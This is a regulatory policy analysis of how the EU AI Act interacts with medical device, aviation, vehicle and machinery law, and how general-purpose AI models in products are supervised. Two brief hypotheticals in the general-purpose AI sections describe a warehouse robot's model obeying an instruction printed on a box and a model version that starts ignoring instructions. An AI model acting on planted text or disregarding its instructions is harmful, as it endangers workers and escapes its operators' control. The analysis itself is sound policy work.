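No study can yet compare devices under the AI Act with devices under sector law alone, because the Act's high-risk duties haven't begun. The best available evidence comes from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI devices under medical device law. Most reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't require a prospective trial in patients.

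*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices with recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for factors such as medical specialty and type of manufacturer.

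A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker connection between recalls and a lack of clinical studies. It examined 903 devices and how long each stayed on the market before a recall. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but much of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges.

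Problems with how people used the device stood out more. Ren and colleagues combined American incident reports with safety notices from 18 European countries. Devices with reported usage problems had about three times the risk of recall, although the estimate ranged from almost no difference to more than ten times the risk. Manufacturers often send a safety notice when they take corrective action, so some notices may have been part of the recall rather than an early warning. Even so, the finding somewhat supports Health Action International's argument that rules should cover hospitals as well as manufacturers.

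Recalls reveal only the faults that somebody noticed. If a program works slightly worse for one group of patients, each missed diagnosis may look like an ordinary error. Finding the pattern requires results for each group, which are often missing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that public documents reported a clinical study for 505 of the 903 devices. Of those 505, only 29% gave information by sex and 23% by age. The paper measured reporting, not performance, so it doesn't show that the other devices work worse for women or older people.

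Article 13 of the AI Act would help with this problem by requiring a system's instructions to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people. A hospital could then check whether a program suits its own patients before buying it.

### Evidence from European products

European device law demands more clinical evidence than the 510(k) procedure, so the American results may not apply in Europe. But manufacturers there don't have to publish most of what they give to notified bodies, so researchers have to rely largely on journal articles.

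In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) searched for articles on 173 AI products with a CE mark. By March 2023, they found at least one peer-reviewed article for 66% of the products, compared with 36% of 100 products in 2020. Only 31% of the products had an article that examined effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs. Fewer than half of the newer articles were independent of the manufacturer.

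These figures reflect the old device rules more than the current ones, because most of the products came onto the market before the Medical Devices Regulation took effect in May 2021. The number of new products then fell, from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues attribute this partly to the stricter regulation and partly to a saturated market. If they are right, device law can screen products quite severely without the AI Act, although the fall doesn't show whether the law kept out bad products or good ones.

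The evidence for pathology software is similarly thin. Of the 26 approved products in *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, 42% had a peer-reviewed article that tested the software on outside data. Among the studies that described the scanner, about two thirds used only one type. A hospital with a different scanner would learn little from those studies about how the software would perform on its own slides.

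Buyers also get little information about how manufacturers developed these products. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 European radiology products in class IIb against 55 questions, and the median score was 29%. The documentation often lacked information on training data and warnings about using the product with different populations or in different medical settings. Notified bodies may have seen much more, so the low scores don't mean that nobody checked.

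These studies support some of the AI Act's additions, especially its rules on data and on information for hospitals. They give less support to horizontal rules as the remedy for weak clinical evidence, the most common problem they found. The AI Act doesn't require trials that measure patients' health, and stricter clinical requirements would belong in device law.

There is no comparable body of evidence for lifts, toys or pressure equipment. Medical device law has detailed software rules and experienced assessors, so its record may make regulating AI through sectoral laws look more effective than it would be for other products. The AI Act could add more where sectoral laws barely mention software, but fewer of the products under those laws contain AI whose failure could injure someone.

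### Discrimination and other fundamental rights

A product can be safe and still raise questions about fundamental rights. Suppose radiologists working alone find 70% of tumours in every group of women. With a program's help, they find 90% in one group and 75% in another. Every group is better off, so the program might pass a test that weighs benefits against risks. But women in the second group gain much less, perhaps because the program's developer collected few images from them.

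Device law treats bias mainly as a problem of safety and performance. This covers many cases of bias, because a missed tumour is a medical harm whatever caused it. The AI Act also requires the manufacturer to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It doesn't require equal accuracy for every group, so the program in the example could still be lawful, but the company would have to look into the difference in accuracy before selling it.

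Other laws protect patients' rights under either route. EU data protection law applies to health data, device law requires informed consent for clinical studies, and hospitals must follow general rules against discrimination. But these laws do little to make manufacturers check for discrimination during development, when better data is easier to collect.

The AI Act gives patients fewer rights than some descriptions suggest. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano et al., 2025) includes a right to explanation in its comparison of health laws. In the Act, that right covers decisions based on the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage, so a woman can't rely on it when AI has helped to assess her mammogram. Similarly, public hospitals must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain Annex III systems, but not for AI that is high-risk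 only because it is a medical device.

For most medical AI, the Act therefore protects fundamental rights mainly through the manufacturer's duties on risk and data. If devices moved to Section B, the Commission could copy those duties into device law, but they would have to fit among requirements written for safety and performance. The pending bill doesn't mention the AI Act's separate duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. Device makers would still have to report a program that injured a patient, but not one that broke discrimination law without injuring anyone.

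## What becomes of AI requirements after a sector is moved

Supporters of the sectoral route say that the AI Act's requirements will reappear in product law, and opponents fear that many will not. Aviation and cars have been in Section B since the Act became law, so their experience is the best available evidence, though there is little of it. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the articles that require the Commission to consider AI requirements in these sectors have applied only since 27 July 2026. Regulators who acted before then had no legal duty to do so.

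### Aviation has a plan but no binding AI rules yet

Article 108 of the AI Act amended the EU's 2018 aviation safety law. Under the amendment, the Commission must take into account the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components. The 2024 text applied this duty to rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, but not to other parts of the aviation law, such as the rules on air operations and aerodromes, and some of the training rules.

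The 2026 regulation added the duty to seven more articles. Lawmakers called this a "technical correction", meant to ensure that aviation rules fully cover the AI requirements. The change did not strengthen the duty. The Commission still has no deadline and must not interfere with aviation's existing certification and enforcement systems.

The technical work falls to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, which certifies aircraft designs and drafts most of the rules that the Commission adopts. EASA published its first AI roadmap in February 2020, more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it evidently had its own reasons to work on AI.

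On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, explicitly in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The specifications cover technical assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to what EASA calls Level 1 and Level 2 systems. A Level 1 system assists people, for example by comparing diversion airports for a pilot, who then chooses one. A Level 2 system can make decisions or act by itself while a person oversees it.

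EASA can adopt these specifications without the Commission, but they are not yet linked to the binding rules for pilots, airlines or manufacturers. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), the agency's work programme, gives dates for each step. The table compares these dates with where things stood on 10 September, as reported in Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

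| Step | Planned dates | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General specifications | Consultation in late 2025, adoption in 2027 | Consultation closed in March, EASA still has to respond to comments |
| Binding rules for the areas named in the 2024 text of Article 108 | Consultation in early 2026, Commission rules in 2027 | Proposal not yet published |
| Binding rules for other areas, such as aerodromes | Consultation in late 2026, Commission rules in 2028 | Consultation not yet due |

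The second proposal was therefore at least five months late, which makes binding rules in 2027 less likely. EASA drew up this plan before the correction to Article 108. Aerodromes now fall under the same legal duty as drones and airworthiness, but the plan schedules their rules a year later.

Meanwhile, in June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a new version of its AI concept paper. The new version extends EASA's technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3, where AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The paper is not binding, but manufacturers can use it to see what evidence EASA is likely to want.

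The lack of binding AI rules also matters less in aviation than it would elsewhere, because EASA can set special conditions for an individual aircraft design when existing rules do not adequately cover a new feature. A manufacturer that wanted to certify a neural network for landing would have to satisfy EASA before selling the aircraft, even if the general specifications were not ready.

### The main rules for automated cars are older than the AI Act

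For cars, the duty to take AI requirements into account is narrow. Article 109 of the AI Act attaches it to the part of the 2019 vehicle safety regulation on automated vehicles. That part does not cover an ordinary car's AI emergency brake. Article 107 adds a similar duty to the general type approval law, but only for certain delegated acts.

The Commission had already used its power to regulate automated vehicles in August 2022, two years before the AI Act entered into force. Its implementing regulation covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles and robotaxis. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle can handle normal traffic, emergencies, its own failures and reaching the limits of the conditions it was designed for. The approval authority examines the safety concept, audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests the vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer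 must report safety-related events.

Many of the other technical rules for cars come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva. Its Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, lets a car steer, brake and accelerate by itself on motorways if the driver can take over when asked. Two other regulations cover cybersecurity and software updates. The forum has since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving, which relies heavily on the manufacturer's structured argument that the system is safe and on audits of how the company manages safety.

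The rules from 2020 and 2022 can't show whether the AI Act's instruction works, because regulators wrote them before the Act existed. The first proper test will be how the Commission deals with Articles 8 to 15 when it next revises the 2022 regulation. Vehicles appear to have no timetable comparable to EASA's. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification that also cover the car and aviation regimes, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. These should help a carmaker work out whether an AI system is high-risk, but they add no duties.

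### How close they come to the AI Act

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarised what its framework covers. The table compares this with the rules for automated cars.

| AI Act requirement | Aviation: EASA's framework, not yet binding | Automated cars: EU and UN rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | Controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on quality and representativeness | No comparable general rule on training data; authorities mainly assess behaviour and safety management |
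| Logging (Article 12) | Monitoring to detect incidents, data drift and unexpected behaviour | Records of events such as activation, requests to take over, serious failures and collisions |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A workable human role, with training, alerts, override and recovery | A driver who can take over, or a vehicle that can stop safely without one |
| Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Tests of robustness, including unusual conditions, and attention to cyber threats | Tests of failures and critical traffic situations, with separate cybersecurity rules |

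EASA comes closer to the AI Act on data than car regulators do. Its paper states that a machine-learning model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it. Car regulators have mostly chosen to test what the system does, as the suppliers' association CLEPA recommended in 2020.

Behavioural tests work well when they resemble what the system will meet on the road. The UN regulation on emergency braking in cars, for example, uses a pedestrian dummy that crosses in front of the vehicle. A network could pass that test and still miss someone bending down to pick up a dropped bag. More scenarios would help, but nobody can test them all. A review of the training data might show that it contains hardly any people in that position. But a well-chosen dataset does not prove that the car will brake in time, so the AI Act's data requirement would add to the driving tests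 and could not replace them.

Both sectors have adapted human oversight to their own products. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants authorities to ask whether the person could realistically perform the expected role when something goes wrong. For a driverless shuttle, regulators put more weight on the vehicle's ability to reach a safe stop. Requiring someone to watch the shuttle's every decision would make little sense, which supports the industry's argument for sector-specific rules.

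Aviation also provides some evidence against the fear that safety regulators will ignore fundamental rights. EASA's framework includes fairness and non-discrimination, and in November 2025 EASA presented slides showing its ethics objectives alongside the AI Act's wording on biased data. But the framework will protect people's rights only as far as the final rules oblige companies to follow it.

EASA limits some of its requirements according to how much people rely on the AI. For example, a maintenance company might use a program to find patterns in inspection reports. EASA suggests that the program may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for the task) if staff independently verify everything it produces, but that it would if they act on its output without checking. The AI Act makes a cruder distinction, since most of its detailed requirements depend on whether a system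 is high-risk.

### The machinery act is at an early stage

Machinery has a firmer timetable than aviation or cars, because the Commission must put AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. In August 2026, Ståhl and Romani wrote that the Commission had launched a proposal to do this. No draft appears to be public yet, so it is unclear which requirements the Commission will copy closely and which it will rewrite.

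To meet the August 2028 deadline, the Commission should send the delegated act to the Parliament and the Council by early April, because they can take up to four months to object. If it waited until April, manufacturers might see the final requirements only a few months before they had to follow them. Most companies interviewed by Kilian and colleagues said they needed about a year to implement a single standard.

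The Commission could still act after missing a deadline. The amending regulation gives it the power to do so for five years from July 2026, with automatic extensions unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Parliament, the Council or a member state could take the Commission to court for failing to act.

Sweden sued the Commission over an earlier deadline. An EU law on biocides, which are disinfectants and pesticides for non-agricultural use, required the Commission to adopt criteria by December 2013 for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that it had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, and they applied from June 2018. A deadline lets others enforce the Commission's duty in court, but it does not guarantee that the rules arrive on time.

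Standards work has a similar problem. Lawmakers want the Commission to ask the European standards organisations for documents that combine AI requirements with those of each product law. These would build on the AI Act's own harmonised standards, which are late. Machinery makers may rely on the general standards in the meantime, but there are no AI requirements for machinery that those standards could support until the Commission adopts the delegated act.

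According to a note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, industry has welcomed the 2026 regulation because it aims to simplify compliance. Manufacturers won't know how much simpler compliance has become until they can compare the delegated act with what they do now.

### What applies to a machine sold before August 2028

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until August 2028, even to products that stayed in Section A, such as lifts and toys. Until then, moving machinery out of Section A does not reduce protection for buyers of new machines.

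Under the 2024 text, these duties would have begun in August 2027, so a high-risk AI system in a machine first sold in January 2028 would have had to meet them. Because of the postponement, it will not. The postponement covers all products, so this would have happened even if machinery had stayed where it was.

The table below shows how the date of sale matters for the forklift with an AI brake. It assumes that the brake is high-risk and that the manufacturer has not sold the model before.

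| Date of sale | Law on the machine | AI Act duties if machinery had stayed in Section A |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The 2006 Machinery Directive, with general safety duties | None yet |
| March 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation, with some AI provisions | None yet |
| January 2028 | The Machinery Regulation and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | None yet because of the postponement |
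| September 2028 | The same laws, plus the Commission's AI requirements if they are on time | High-risk duties apply |

Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers, points out that the new regulation applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period. The regulation's AI provisions also apply from that day, although it remains unclear whether they cover a frozen network like the forklift's.

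Ståhl and Romani write that the Machinery Regulation currently contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Their own organisation, ETUC, has been more positive, writing in a reply to an industry paper that the regulation "expressly addresses" new risks, including cybersecurity and the use of AI. Both statements can be true, since the regulation covers some AI hazards but not training data.

The gap is smallest for cybersecurity. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected products, applies to most machines with a data connection, and its main duties begin in December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's cybersecurity requirements can also count as meeting those of the AI Act. A networked forklift will therefore have to meet detailed security rules several months before the AI requirements are due.

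Some AI requirements could be lost from August 2028 because of the move. The Commission might carry over only part of the Act or finish late. Even if it does everything lawmakers asked, some duties will disappear because the list of articles it must reflect omits them. These include the duties of the warehouse operator and of companies that supply AI models to machine builders.

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights also lose a source of information. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, an equality body can obtain documents that market surveillance authorities hold under the Act. Suppose a factory's AI safety system repeatedly fails to detect workers with dark skin. If machinery had stayed in Section A, an equality body could have used Article 77 to get the system's technical documentation. After the move, the body must rely on whatever powers it has under other laws.

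### "Taken into account", "reflected" and "equivalent"

Lawmakers used three different instructions to connect the AI Act with sector law.

| | "Taken into account" | "Reflected" | "Equivalent or higher" protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Aviation, cars and the other original Section B sectors | Machinery | The eleven laws still in Section A |
| Must the Commission act? | No, it must consider the AI requirements if it adopts certain rules | Yes | Yes, where sector law passes the test |
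| Deadline | None | Requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 | Commission must adopt the acts by 2 August 2027 |
| If the Commission does nothing | Sector law stays as it is | Sector law stays as it is, but the Commission breaks the law | AI Act duties apply in full |

The last row matters most in practice. Delay leaves manufacturers with fewer requirements in aviation, cars and machinery, whose laws are in Section B. It leaves them with more for products in Section A, because Article 2(13) only lets the Commission remove duties that would otherwise apply. An industry that wants lighter rules can therefore wait if its law is in Section B, but has to persuade the Commission to act if its law is in Section A.

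"Taken into account" is the weakest instruction. A court could annul the Commission's rules for AI in robotaxis if the Commission had not considered the AI Act's requirements at all. But the Commission could consider the requirement on training data and decide, with reasons, that road tests made it unnecessary. In the preamble to the 2026 regulation, lawmakers write that sector laws "will, in due course," include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. This shows what they expect, but the preamble cannot create a duty that is not in the articles.

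The word "reflected" requires a result. Under the machinery provision, the Commission must take the AI Act's objectives into account, but it must *ensure* that the relevant requirements are reflected and that the level of protection is consistent with the Act. Lawmakers used both expressions in the same provision, which suggests that they meant different things by them.

The Commission does not have to copy the AI Act's wording, however. Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep certain records of safety decisions for a year. The Commission could reasonably keep the longer period and add any events that the Machinery Regulation does not cover. It would have much more difficulty arguing that machinery law already reflects Article 10, because that law has no general rule on training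 data.

The test in Article 2(13) is stricter in a different way, because the Commission has to compare each AI Act duty with something that already exists in sector law. Strong clinical trial evidence would not justify dropping the logging requirement for a medical device, since the two serve different purposes. Because sector law must give equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights", a company might argue that matching the Act on safety alone is enough. The second condition, that the limitation must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection, should defeat that argument for any duty that also protects people from discrimination.

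### What to expect for machinery and medical devices

EASA's work shows that a weak instruction can lead to detailed requirements if a capable regulator already wants them. The AI Act gave EASA a list to work from, but the agency had begun years earlier. Even if EASA keeps to its planned dates, binding rules for the first areas will arrive about three years after the AI Act entered into force. That would be sooner than under other product laws, for which TÜV AI.Lab forecast new requirements in the early to mid-2030s.

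The Commission has two years to do the same for machinery. In some ways this is simpler than EASA's task of fitting AI into more than a dozen regulations, because the Commission can write one act and take much of the wording from the AI Act. But no machinery agency has spent years developing the technical detail. Machinery law will most likely get fairly general AI requirements close to the deadline, and the standards that explain them will come later.

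The pending bill would leave the Commission free to add no AI requirements for medical devices, which makes it closer to the arrangement for cars and aviation than to the one for machinery. The device sector is likely to get useful guidance, because it has experienced assessors and a coordination group that has already compared the two laws in detail. But guidance does not bind manufacturers, and the sector has no body that, like EASA, has both the staff to draft rules and the power to refuse approval.

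The Commission's decisions under Article 2(13) should provide better evidence by August 2027. To remove a duty for medical devices, the Commission must identify the provision in device law that protects patients equally well. If it can do this for most of the AI Act's requirements, the industry's complaint about duplication will look stronger. If it finds equivalents only for risk management and documentation, members of the Parliament and governments will have a list of what the device bill needs to add.

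Aviation and cars are a limited guide to what would happen with medical devices or machinery, because their products reach the market differently. A public authority approves every aircraft design and vehicle type before sale, and it can ask hard questions even when the written rules barely cover AI. Notified bodies do something similar for most medical software, although they often examine only a sample of a company's products in detail. Most machinery manufacturers assess their own products. EASA can demand evidence about the data used to train an aircraft's AI before anyone flies in the aircraft, but an authority may not look at the training data for a forklift's AI until after an accident if the manufacturer can lawfully assess the forklift alone.

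## Whether product rules control general-purpose AI

The forklift's manufacturer trained the braking network for one job. A manufacturer can instead buy access to a general-purpose AI model and use it to read scans or steer a robot, while other customers use the same model to write software or answer medical questions. Product law covers the scan reader and the robot, but control of the model itself depends on a different part of the AI Act.

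### Duties on the model, the system and the product

The law regulates such a product at three layers. One company may be responsible for all three, but responsibility is often split between two or three companies.

| Layer | Who has the duties | Main duties | Effect of moving the product's law to Section B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that develops the general-purpose model | Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act | None |
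| System | The company that builds an AI system and sells it under its own name | The AI Act's high-risk duties, if the system qualifies | The duties no longer apply directly |
| Product | The manufacturer of the machine, car or device | The product's own safety law | No change until the Commission adds AI requirements |

Every maker of a general-purpose model must maintain technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as the testing company Nemko explains. Article 53 also requires makers to tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. Article 54 requires makers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

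Article 55 places additional duties on makers of models with "systemic risk", meaning very capable models whose harmful effects could spread widely. Makers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models.

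The exemption for Section B products does not change the duties of general-purpose AI model providers. Article 2(2) applies to "AI systems classified as high-risk", and the Act treats models and systems separately. A lab whose model steers a car therefore has the same duties under Articles 53 to 55 as it would if the model only ran a chatbot. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation did not change those articles.

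A carmaker might train a general-purpose model and install it in its own cars. According to the Act's preamble, a company that builds its own model into a system it sells has also placed the model on the market. The carmaker would then have to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, even though Article 2(2) exempts the system. These duties, set out in Articles 53 to 55, wouldn't apply to most driving software, because a model that can only drive isn't general-purpose.

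Moving a product to Section B removes the rules that connect general-purpose models to the high-risk systems built on them. Article 25 of the AI Act requires model suppliers to help the companies that build high-risk systems, and Article 75 lets national authorities get help in obtaining information about a model. Neither article applies to high-risk systems in Section B products.

### Why a general assistant isn't a medical device

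These routes matter only if a product law applies, which usually depends on the intended purpose the maker declares. Medical device law defines "intended purpose" much as the AI Act does.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this approach in 2012, when a competitor argued that the Dutch company BioSemi needed certification for equipment that recorded brain activity. The court ruled that such equipment is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, even if it measures something doctors also measure.

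Suppose a woman uploads her mammogram to a general-purpose assistant and asks whether she has cancer. The assistant points to a suspicious area and recommends a biopsy. Its developer has never advertised it for diagnosis and states in the terms of use that it isn't a medical device. The specialised mammogram software needs clinical evidence and an assessment by a notified body before it can give a radiologist similar information, but the assistant needs neither. Because the assistant isn't a product covered by a law in Annex I, it also isn't high-risk under Article 6(1), and moving medical devices to Section B wouldn't affect it.

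Sales statements count towards the intended purpose, so a developer that advertised its assistant as a way to find tumours would have trouble relying on a disclaimer in its terms of use. Intermediate cases are harder, such as an assistant with a "health" mode that explains test results but does not promise a diagnosis.

Another company can also bring the assistant under the high-risk rules. If a start-up repackages it as a mammogram reader, the start-up becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The assistant's developer must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the start-up access for testing, unless the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The same terms of use can therefore keep the developer outside device law and relieve it of the duty to help the start-up.

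The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses the maker didn't intend, and requires providers of high-risk systems to consider it when they assess risks. That duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so it doesn't cover the assistant. Its developer may know that people ask it about lumps and chest pains and still not have to meet any of the requirements for a medical device.

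Lawmakers chose a broader test for the 2026 ban on "nudifier" apps. The ban covers systems meant for making fake intimate images, as well as other systems if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A developer therefore can't avoid the ban by stating a different purpose in its terms of use.

A similar test for medical advice would cover the assistant that reads mammograms, but it would be much harder to write. Medical information is often useful, while nobody has a legitimate need for the banned images. A broad rule might lead developers to block harmless explanations of a blood test along with unreliable diagnoses.

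For now, the AI Act could address bad medical advice from a general assistant mainly through its rules for general-purpose models. Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, so the maker of a very capable model might have to assess and reduce the risk from millions of people following the model's advice. This duty doesn't require the clinical evidence that medical device law requires for a single product that reads scans.

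### A general-purpose model in a warehouse robot

A robot is a machine whatever software it runs, so its builder can't avoid product law by calling it general-purpose. It is harder to determine how much of the AI model that runs it the law covers.

Suppose a company makes a wheeled warehouse robot with an arm and pays an AI lab to use its model. A worker asks the robot to fetch the blue crate from aisle four. The model interprets the request, finds the crate in the camera images and sends commands to the wheels and arm.

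In one version of the robot, a laser scanner with conventional software cuts the power whenever a person comes too close. The model plans the work and has no safety function. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess AI only if the AI has both a safety function and self-evolving behaviour, so the manufacturer can normally assess this robot itself. The planning software is then not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

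If an AI model that plans a robot's actions has it put a heavy crate too near the edge of a shelf, the crate may fall on a worker an hour later, after the robot has moved away. That danger can make the planning software a safety component, but the software still isn't high-risk under the AI Act, because the robot doesn't need third-party assessment.

If the manufacturer instead leaves out the scanner and lets the model decide when to stop for people, the model has a safety function. A notified body must then assess that part of the robot if the model counts as "self-evolving", the term that also left the forklift's status uncertain. The argument that this model counts is stronger than it was for the forklift's frozen network, because the lab may replace the model remotely with a new version, and the robot may store notes about the warehouse that affect its later decisions. A manufacturer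 could reply that neither of these is learning in the regulation's sense.

If a notified body does assess the robot, it examines the safety system in that machine and has no reason to check whether the model can also write malware or give medical advice. But some of the model's general abilities matter in a warehouse. A model that reads text might follow an instruction printed on a box, which a network trained only to recognise people could not do. An assessor used to conventional machine controls might not think to test for this.

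The AI Act's system for designating notified bodies would help with such cases. It has separate codes for systems built on general-purpose models and for "agentic AI", so authorities must consider whether a body has the relevant expertise. But the accompanying product codes cover only Section A, which excludes machinery. A notified body designated only under machinery law can therefore assess the robot.

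### What the lab must tell the robot maker

Under Article 53, the robot maker has a right to some information about the model, whichever section covers its product. This includes the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats and, where applicable, the type and origin of its training data. The lab may protect its trade secrets, and it doesn't have to disclose how often the model fails to detect a kneeling person in a dim aisle, which it may never have measured.

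The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires for high-risk systems goes further. For a medical robot, which is still in Section A, it could provide for access to test the model on images from operating theatres, or for notice before the lab replaces the version that the notified body assessed.

In July 2026, the European Union made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. The same regulation exempted machinery from the article and did not require the Commission to add an equivalent provision to machinery law.

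The difference is largest for some open models. Article 53 exempts the makers of freely licensed models from preparing information for companies that build on them, unless the model has systemic risk. Article 25(4) also has an exception for free software, but it doesn't cover general-purpose models. The maker of a medical robot can therefore require a written agreement with the developer of an open model, while the maker of a warehouse robot may have no right to anything beyond the public summary of the training content. The warehouse robot's maker can still download an open model and test it as much as it likes, which it can't do with a model it only rents.

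The Commission probably couldn't fix this omission through its delegated acts, because these will add health and safety requirements for machines, and the lab doesn't sell a machine. The acts can require the robot maker to document how it used the lab's model, since the AI Act's documentation rules cover this, but they can't easily make the lab answer questions. This would change if the lab marketed its model specifically to stop robots near people, because software sold separately as a safety component is itself covered by the Machinery Regulation.

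The effect of the omission depends mainly on the buyer. A large robot manufacturer can write everything in Article 25(4) into its contract with a lab, which will probably agree if it wants the business. A company with 50 employees that accepts a lab's standard terms has little chance of getting special access or advance notice of updates. It can choose another model or keep the laser scanner, and it must if it can't show that its robot is safe. That obligation protects workers to some extent even without Article 25, but only if the company realises what information it lacks.

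### Who supervises after July 2026

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models throughout the EU. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the new Article 75(1) gives the AI Office exclusive power over two groups: systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that developed the model, and systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

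Four kinds of system are exceptions to the first group:

- systems related to products covered by any law in Annex I;
- systems in the critical infrastructure category of Annex III;
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

| Example | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the system |
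|---|---|---|
| A lab's chatbot, running on its own model | AI Office | AI Office |
| A start-up's chatbot, running on the lab's model | AI Office | National authority |
| The lab's own scan reader, sold as a medical device | AI Office | National authority |
| A warehouse robot that uses the lab's model | AI Office | National authority, under machinery law |
| A chatbot built into a very large online platform | AI Office | AI Office |

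The exception for products covers both sections of Annex I. The scan reader would stay with national authorities even if lawmakers moved medical devices to Section B, so moving a product law between sections doesn't change which systems the AI Office directly controls. In the preamble to the amending regulation, lawmakers say they made the exceptions because responsibility needs to stay with national authorities in sectors that have their own supervision.

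The move makes it harder for national authorities to get the AI Office's help when investigating a high-risk system. If an authority can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. Under Article 2(2), this provision doesn't apply to Section B products, so an inspector investigating an accident with the warehouse robot can't rely on it. The AI Office could still choose to use its own powers over the lab.

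For systems it supervises exclusively, the AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to explain how their systems work and impose daily penalties. These considerable powers cover a lab's own chatbot but not the robot. Lawmakers also required in the Act that the Office have adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

### Can control of the product make up for a general model?

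Supporters of the sectoral route have a good argument about general-purpose models that doesn't depend on compliance costs. A machinery expert can test what a particular robot does, even though nobody can test everything the model inside it might do. The Machinery Regulation already requires limits on what a self-evolving machine can do. A speed limit in the motor controller works whatever the model outputs, and a scanner can stop the robot independently of the model. On this view, the best way to control a general-purpose model is to put it in a product with limited powers and have specialists check those limits.

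Checks at the point of harm work well for physical hazards that engineers can contain, but less well when the product's value comes from the model's judgement. A program that summarises a patient's records has no equivalent of a speed limit, because the harm comes from what it leaves out. The checks also depend on somebody being required to make them, and most machinery manufacturers assess their own products.

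Critics of the sectoral route worry more that knowledge about a model will be split between authorities. The same model might control a robot, power a talking toy and help write a surgeon's notes. If a new version starts to ignore certain instructions, the signs could reach three different authorities, each with too few cases to recognise a common cause. The AI Office, which knows the most about the model, may hear the least about the products. Labs must report serious incidents to the Office, but this helps only if manufacturers tell the labs what happened.

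Keeping all products under the AI Act's main rules would only partly fix the division of oversight. Article 75(1) leaves products to national authorities under either route, and providers of high-risk products report accidents to those authorities. The sectoral route makes this existing division worse by removing Articles 25 and 75(3) and by not requiring machinery assessors to have a designation for general-purpose AI.

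The same critics see each exemption as a precedent. After machinery left the main rules, manufacturers in other sectors could ask why their products should remain under them, and lawmakers are already considering a similar change for medical devices. There is less evidence that the pressure for exemptions has spread from AI systems to models. The July 2026 regulation did not change Articles 53 to 55, and it gave the AI Office more power over systems that labs build on their own models. It did remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice for model makers through an implementing act, on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect, but this was a modest loss compared with the machinery exemption.

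### Is product safety law the wrong starting point?

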